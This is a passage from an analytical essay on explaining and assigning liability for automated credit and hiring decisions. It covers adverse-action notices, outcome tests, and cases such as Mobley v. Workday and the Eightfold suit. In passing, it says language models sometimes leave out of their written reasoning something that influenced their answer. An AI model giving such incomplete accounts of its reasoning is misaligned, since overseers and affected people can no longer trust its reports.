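| Recent credit checks | Yes | 7 | Refusal |
| Use of existing credit | No | 5.5 | Loan |
| Length of credit history | No | 5.5 | Loan |

If the record overstates how much credit the applicant is using, correcting that entry would secure the loan, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would have listed every factor in this example, but real models usually have many more than four.

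The lender can't fix this just by ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve. Shanklin and colleagues point out that if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either problem. They conclude that the legal text alone doesn't determine which method to use, and that lenders need to justify their choice by the purpose of the notice. They find good grounds for comparing the applicant with someone close to the passing score, since the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a much stronger applicant, although their method allows either comparison.

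### What a lender could truthfully write

Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a European bank would have to tell the same applicant more. It could write:

> We used four facts about you: an income of 40,000, two years in your current job, one missed payment, and debts at 30% of your income. The model's score was below our limit. You would have received the loan if your income had been 42,000, or if you had been in your current job for six months, with your other details unchanged.

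The applicant would see the mistake in the first sentence. Everything in the letter is accurate, and a bank could write it about a network of any size, because it only has to look up the inputs and rerun the model with different ones. If the bank rents the model, it needs query access and an assurance that the platform hasn't changed the model since the decision.

The list of data is the more dependable part of this letter. A bank could truthfully mention only the income of 42,000, and the applicant would learn nothing about the job entry from that sentence. With hundreds of inputs, the list would be long, and some entries might be statistics the applicant couldn't check. But people can check many facts about their own lives better than an auditor can.

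It is less clear whether the letter describes the "principles actually applied". CK's expert believed that a formula and its values would make her score understandable. Nobody can state the principles of a large network that way. The bank can truthfully say that more time in the job lowered this applicant's score, but it can't say what policy this serves, because there isn't one. Any reason it offers, such as that long service suggests a borrower is close to retirement, would be a guess.

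Attribution scores wouldn't fill this gap. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that explanations limited to technical details don't give applicants knowledge they can act on. It cites experiments in which people who received LIME, SHAP and similar explanations were unsure what to make of them, and a study in which tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike those they normally worked with. It also warns that a general description of a model can mislead an individual. For example, income may carry half the weight overall even though credit history decided that person's case.

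The paper does not conclude that lenders should say nothing. An applicant can understand that two years in a job counted against them without knowing why that should be a reason to refuse a loan. Explaining how a rule affected someone is different from justifying the rule, and a bank that can't justify a rule should consider whether to use it.

### Human decisions are opaque too

A common objection is that these duties hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. A loan officer can't describe what happened in their brain, and may sincerely believe they refused an applicant because of debts when the real reason was the applicant's accent. Similarly, language models sometimes leave out of their written reasoning something that influenced their answer. If we accept a loan officer's account, it seems unfair to reject a network because nobody can read its weights.

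This is a good argument against demanding a complete account of a network's internal computation before anyone may use it, but a poor one against requiring reasons for its decisions. Congress required American lenders to give reasons long before deep networks made credit decisions. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the requirement was partly meant to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they have to explain themselves. The opacity of human decisions was part of the case for this requirement, so it can hardly justify exempting lenders that use deep networks.

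Networks and people are also opaque in different ways. An applicant can tell a loan officer about a mistake in the record, and the officer can recognise its importance even if no form has a box for it. A credit network uses only its inputs. But a bank can rerun a network on the same application thousands of times with one detail changed, while an officer would remember the earlier versions. This makes a network easier to test for discrimination than a person, though outsiders can run these tests only if the company lets them. A platform that defends its network by comparing it to a person, but refuses such tests, gives up the main way the network could be more open.

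Someone turned away by a prejudiced bank officer can try another branch, but if most banks in a country rent the same model, the same mistaken rule may lead all of them to reject an applicant.

### Contesting, human review and outcome tests

Explanation is one of several protections. When a company relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision, the GDPR also gives the person the right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. A person can use these rights to get a mistake corrected, which an explanation alone can't do. But the rights still depend on explanation, because a person has to suspect a mistake before they can contest it. If 1,000 refused applicants have a wrong entry in their records and only 50 notice, even a perfect appeals process will help only those 50. BEUC similarly considers the right to complain to a regulator ineffective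 without information that a person can act on.

A human reviewer can help if they have evidence the model didn't use and the authority to overrule it. With the wrong job entry, a reviewer who asked for an employment contract would find the error in minutes. A reviewer who sees only the score and the stated reason would probably confirm the refusal, since "length of employment" looks as plausible to a bank employee as to the applicant. Review is also less useful when the record is right but the model's rule is wrong. The reviewer can make an exception for one person, but the rule still applies to everyone who doesn't ask for a review.

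Faults of that kind are easier to find by testing outcomes across many applicants. If a network penalises something more common in one ethnic group, the lender can give every applicant an accurate and innocent-looking reason, and only a comparison of approval rates will show the pattern. Explanations may therefore do less to help people recognise discrimination than BEUC hopes. Outcome tests, however, can miss mistakes about individuals. A lender can approve every group at the same rate and still refuse one applicant because of somebody else's missed payment.

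Outcome tests have recently lost some of their legal force in the United States. Shanklin and colleagues report that a 2026 rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because of its effect on a group, even if the lender hadn't meant to discriminate. Regulation B still prohibits treating applicants differently because of a characteristic such as race. A gap in approval rates might help prove different treatment, but this is harder to prove when the lender's network learned the pattern by itself.

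The EU has made outcome tests easier to do. A lender can't compare approval rates by ethnic origin without knowing or estimating its applicants' origins, and the GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows developers and deployers to use this data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends. The EU has postponed the requirement for providers of high-risk credit systems to check for bias, along with other rules, to December 2027.

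## Who answers for a decision that nobody can reconstruct

Someone who believes an automated decision was unlawful has to work out whom to hold responsible, then prove the case with records that others keep. This is especially hard in hiring, because several companies may take part in a single rejection.

### One application, four parties

Suppose a woman applies to an insurer for a customer service job. Her CV has a 14-month gap from when she was being treated for cancer. The insurer screens applicants with a vendor's software, which uses an AI developer's language model to turn each CV into numbers. The software gives her 2.5 out of 5, but would have given her 3.5 without the gap. The insurer has set a minimum of 3, and a recruiter rejects everyone below it with one click.

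| | What it knows | Records it may hold | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained the model, but perhaps not that anyone uses it for hiring | Model versions, a log of requests | The vendor, which chose the model for this purpose |
| Software vendor | How the software combines its numbers, but perhaps not why a gap lowers them | Scores, software versions, tests for bias | The insurer, which set the minimum |
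| Employer | The job requirements and whom it hired | Applications and outcomes | The vendor, whose software produced the score |
| Recruiter | The score | One click, with a time | The software, or the employer's instructions |

Each of them could be telling the truth. *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* (Montgomery, 2026) describes two opposite ways companies avoid responsibility. One is to claim that the system acted alone. In 2024 Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot, which had misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount, was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal held the airline responsible. The other is to claim that a person decided. Montgomery objects that a human reviewer usually sees the system's recommendation but not the reasoning behind it. If the insurer's recruiter approves 300 rejections in ten minutes,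 they spend an average of two seconds on each.

### What a claimant has to prove

The applicant has to show what happened and what caused it. For many claims she also has to show that someone was at fault.

To show what happened, she needs the application as the software received it, her score, the minimum score and the model version. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings or thresholds. The vendor may therefore be unable to say which version gave her a 2.5.

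Somebody can show the cause by rerunning the application without the gap and getting 3.5, but only on the same version of the system, which the developer may have retired. Even then, the rerun proves only that she missed the next round because of the gap, and she might still have failed the interview.

The network's opacity matters most in deciding whether the vendor is at fault. The vendor can truthfully say that its engineers never chose to penalise gaps in CVs and could not have found the penalty by reading the weights. But they could have found it by testing the system on CVs with and without gaps, so opacity does not excuse the failure to run that test.

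### The Houston teachers

Secrecy can prevent people from successfully challenging a decision even when the model isn't a deep network. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. SAS kept its methods secret, the district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them.

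In May 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed the teachers' union to take its main claim to trial. The court reasoned that teachers who can't check their scores have no fair way to contest a mistake that may lead to their dismissal. It added that SAS could keep its secrets, because the court could stop the district from using secret scores for such decisions. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

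The teachers won this without anyone explaining the model. But they relied on the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which binds public employers, so the applicant can't use it against a private insurer.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen applications. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. One of them was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing similar work as a contractor. He says another employer turned him down at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

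In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin considered whether a software vendor can be liable under federal discrimination law, which covers employers and their agents. She held that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to its tools. By contrast, a spreadsheet company would not become an agent just because an employer used its program to filter out older applicants.

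Lin asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone from historically Black colleges, while the employers that use it don't know. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday itself had discriminated intentionally, because knowing about an unequal effect is not the same as intending it. Lin allowed Mobley's claim of disparate impact, meaning unequal outcomes for a protected group, to proceed. This claim requires him to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible and connect the two. He didn't have to prove any of this yet, because a court at this stage assumes the alleged facts are true. Lin found the claim plausible given the number of rejections, their timing and the allegation that Workday had used biased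 training data.

The rejections would be much weaker as proof at trial. If a qualified applicant has a 5% chance of passing each screening, the probability of 100 rejections in a row is only 0.6%, but if the chance is 2%, the probability is 13%. These figures assume that the rejections are independent, and they may not be, since the same software may have read much the same CV each time. Mobley also needs data on other applicants, because one person's rejections can't show whether the software responded to race, age, disability or something else, such as an unusual date format.

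On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs its customers' applicant data (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). The judge found that Workday did not control the data because its contract makes the customers the owners (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

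The same ruling let Workday withhold its tests for bias. Its lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected the tests. Workday did not lose this protection by telling the public that it tests for bias. But it had to produce equal-opportunity documents about its own hiring, because it uses the same tools as its customers.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants over 40, potentially millions of people, to join the case, and it has since let three more named plaintiffs join. In March 2026, HR Dive reported that Lin had rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over unequal outcomes.

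On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she held Workday could be directly liable under that law for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. She also let Jill Hughes, one of the new plaintiffs, argue that the tools treat signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. She dismissed another plaintiff's new race claim and struck a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

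No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Workday denies the allegations and says its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

### The suit against Eightfold

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. They relied on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law regulating companies that sell reports on people to lenders, insurers and employers.

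Outten & Golden and Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold combines applications with data from other sources, scores each applicant from 0 to 5 and sends the scores to employers, who often never look at low-scoring applicants. One applicant, Kistler, has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. She applied for jobs at PayPal in December 2025 and did not get an interview. If the score counts as a "consumer report", she should have received a separate notice beforehand, a copy of the report before any rejection and a chance to correct mistakes.

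As Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* points out, this claim doesn't require proof that the software was biased. The plaintiffs also don't have to show why they were rejected, only that Eightfold produced reports without following the required procedure. The insurer's applicant could use such a right to see that her file contained an unexplained gap. But if the entry was accurate, she would have nothing to correct, and she might still not learn how much it had affected the decision.

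Eightfold denies the allegations. In *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*, Jacobs reports that a spokesperson said the company uses only information from candidates and its customers, and added, "We do not scrape social media and the like." Jacobs also reports that the federal government has withdrawn 2024 guidance that supported the plaintiffs' reading of the law. Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to dismiss it. The judge had the final written arguments by July 9, 2026, but had not ruled when Mondaq's *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late* described the case.

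### Six thousand invented applicants

Chad Markey, a medical student with strong recommendations, applied for residencies, the hospital posts in which new doctors train. He received rejections while similar classmates got interviews. His application mentioned a leave of absence for "personal reasons", which he had taken to be treated for a life-threatening illness. He suspected that Cortex, a screening tool from the company Thalamus, had penalised him for the phrase, and he tried to investigate the system from outside.

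Markey created 6,000 synthetic applicants and used AI coding tools to build a version of the system from the company's patents, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq that draws on a WIRED report. His version reportedly gave much better results to medically specific descriptions of a leave than to "personal reasons". Thalamus denies that its AI scored or ranked applicants in Markey's year and says it uses AI to make grades from different schools comparable.

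Comparing applications that differ in one phrase is a good method, but Markey ran it on his own reconstruction. A patent describes what a company might build, and the product may work differently. His results show that a system built this way could penalise a vague phrase, but not that Cortex did so or that he lost an interview because of it. Running the same 6,000 applicants through the actual system, with query access and its settings from that year, could have provided much stronger evidence. Markey also filed a request for his data under New Hampshire's privacy law, which cost nothing.

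### Which of these systems are deep networks

Of the four systems, only Eightfold's is known to use a deep network. The complaint quotes the company's description of "deep learning AI", and an Eightfold engineer has described how the scoring works. A language model first compares the CV with the job. The software then calculates factors such as overlap in skills and fit with past job titles, and combines them into a score in a last step that the engineer calls explainable. But even if a person can follow how the factors produce the score, they may not be able to tell how the language model contributed to those factors.

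EVAAS was a conventional statistical model. Mobley alleges only that Workday uses AI and machine learning, terms that also cover much simpler methods than deep networks. The public account of Markey's test doesn't establish what kind of model Cortex used. Missing or secret information has been the main obstacle for these claimants so far. None of these courts has yet had to decide a case in which the parties could inspect a network but nobody could interpret it.

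### Testing the remedies

Several remedies could help the applicant with the gap in her CV, and none of them requires anyone to explain the network.

| Remedy | What happened | What caused it | Who was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure | Shows it, if the records exist | Shows it, if someone can rerun the model | May reveal ignored warnings |
| Statistics on outcomes | Little help | Evidence for a group, not for her | Unnecessary for disparate impact |
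| Shifted burden of proof | She still needs some evidence | The company may have to disprove it | The company may have to disprove it |
| Strict liability | She must still prove it | She must still prove it | Unnecessary |
| Duty to keep logs | Shows it | Allows a rerun, if the old model survives | May show how carefully people reviewed the score |

**Disclosure.** A court could order a rerun of her application with and without the gap, while a neutral expert watches. This would help her more than a copy of the weights and would protect the vendor's secrets. The ruling on Workday's customer data shows how disclosure can fail when the company that stores the data doesn't legally control it. A court can reduce that risk by dealing with the vendor and its customers together.

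Suppose the software passes 30% of applicants without disabilities and 24% of disabled applicants. Detecting this gap reliably takes about 850 applications from each group. An insurer that receives 100 applications from disabled people has too few, but nine similar employers together would have enough. This is a strong reason to pool evidence from all the vendor's customers, provided the software works in much the same way for each of them. Workday has argued that its screening varies between customers. Employers also often don't know which applicants are disabled.

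Opacity does not necessarily prevent this kind of claim. A claimant normally has to identify the practice that caused the disparity, but Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis. The employer then has to show that the process is related to the job and necessary for the business. The federal government has become less supportive of such claims, though private claimants can still sue. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

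European courts dealt with opaque decisions long before companies used deep networks. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, employees could not tell how their employer had set their pay. The Court of Justice held that if women showed they earned less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. In the 2012 *Meister* case, the Court held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

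Under these rules, the company that chose the system bears the risk of its opacity. The insurer could no longer win just because nobody can explain the score. If its vendor refused to provide records, the insurer might lose a case it deserved to win, so it would have good reason to demand access to them before signing a contract.

California uses a milder version of the same idea. Since October 2025, agencies there have been able to consider whether a company tested for bias, and how, when they assess a discrimination complaint, according to National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). This gives companies a reason to test. It also gives them a reason not to claim legal privilege over the results, since a company that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them.

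Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it was careful. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies this rule to software, including AI, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The directive could greatly help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic network. It could not help the rejected applicant, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a lost job opportunity. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault in AI cases easier to prove.

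Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027, instead divides responsibility by fault. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM, a developer and a deployer are each liable for discrimination in proportion to their fault, and a developer is liable only for uses it intended, documented, marketed or agreed to. Dividing liability this way is fair in principle, but a court can't do it accurately unless it can reconstruct what each company contributed. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* adds that people can correct their data and request human review but get no new right to sue.

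A useful log would contain the application, model version, settings, minimum score, result and the reviewer's action, with timestamps. If each entry takes 20 kilobytes, a million applications fit in 20 gigabytes, so lack of storage doesn't justify failing to keep one. Keeping old models available is harder, because when an employer rents a model, only the platform can save a copy.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk hiring systems to record events automatically, and will require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short, since Mobley's applications go back to 2017. Mondaq's article on notices points out that an employer can't disclose or correct a score that nobody has kept.

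### The case against wider liability

Vendors argue that they supply tools and that employers decide how to use them. In the example, the vendor did not set the minimum of 3 or tell the recruiter to reject everyone below it. An employer could also use a tool for a job it was never designed to assess. Making the vendor pay for every bad outcome would make it liable for decisions it couldn't see. The developer of the language model is even further removed from the decision and may not know that the model is used to read CVs.

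TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* similarly argues that, under credit-reporting law, a company that sells database software does not become a credit bureau just because its customers store personal data in it, and that only legislators should extend the law to AI vendors. This is persuasive if Eightfold only processes what employers give it, but much less so if Eightfold gathers other information and uses it to evaluate people, as the complaint alleges and the company denies.

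The damages could also be very large. The Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, so if a court found a million violations, the minimum would be $100 million, even if most of the applicants would have been rejected anyway. A small vendor might not survive that, and employers might return to human screening, which can be just as biased and leaves fewer records.

Deployers object that they are responsible for software they can't inspect. Vendors' contracts often shift the risk to deployers, according to *AI Hiring Under Fire*. Colorado's law partly addresses this by limiting contract terms that would protect a company from the cost of its own discrimination.

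These are good arguments against making any one party pay for everything, but they don't justify exempting vendors. The insurer can be responsible for the minimum score and for a review that took two seconds. The vendor can be responsible for how its software treats gaps across all its customers, because only the vendor can test that before selling the software. A company that failed to keep a record should not benefit from the record's absence.
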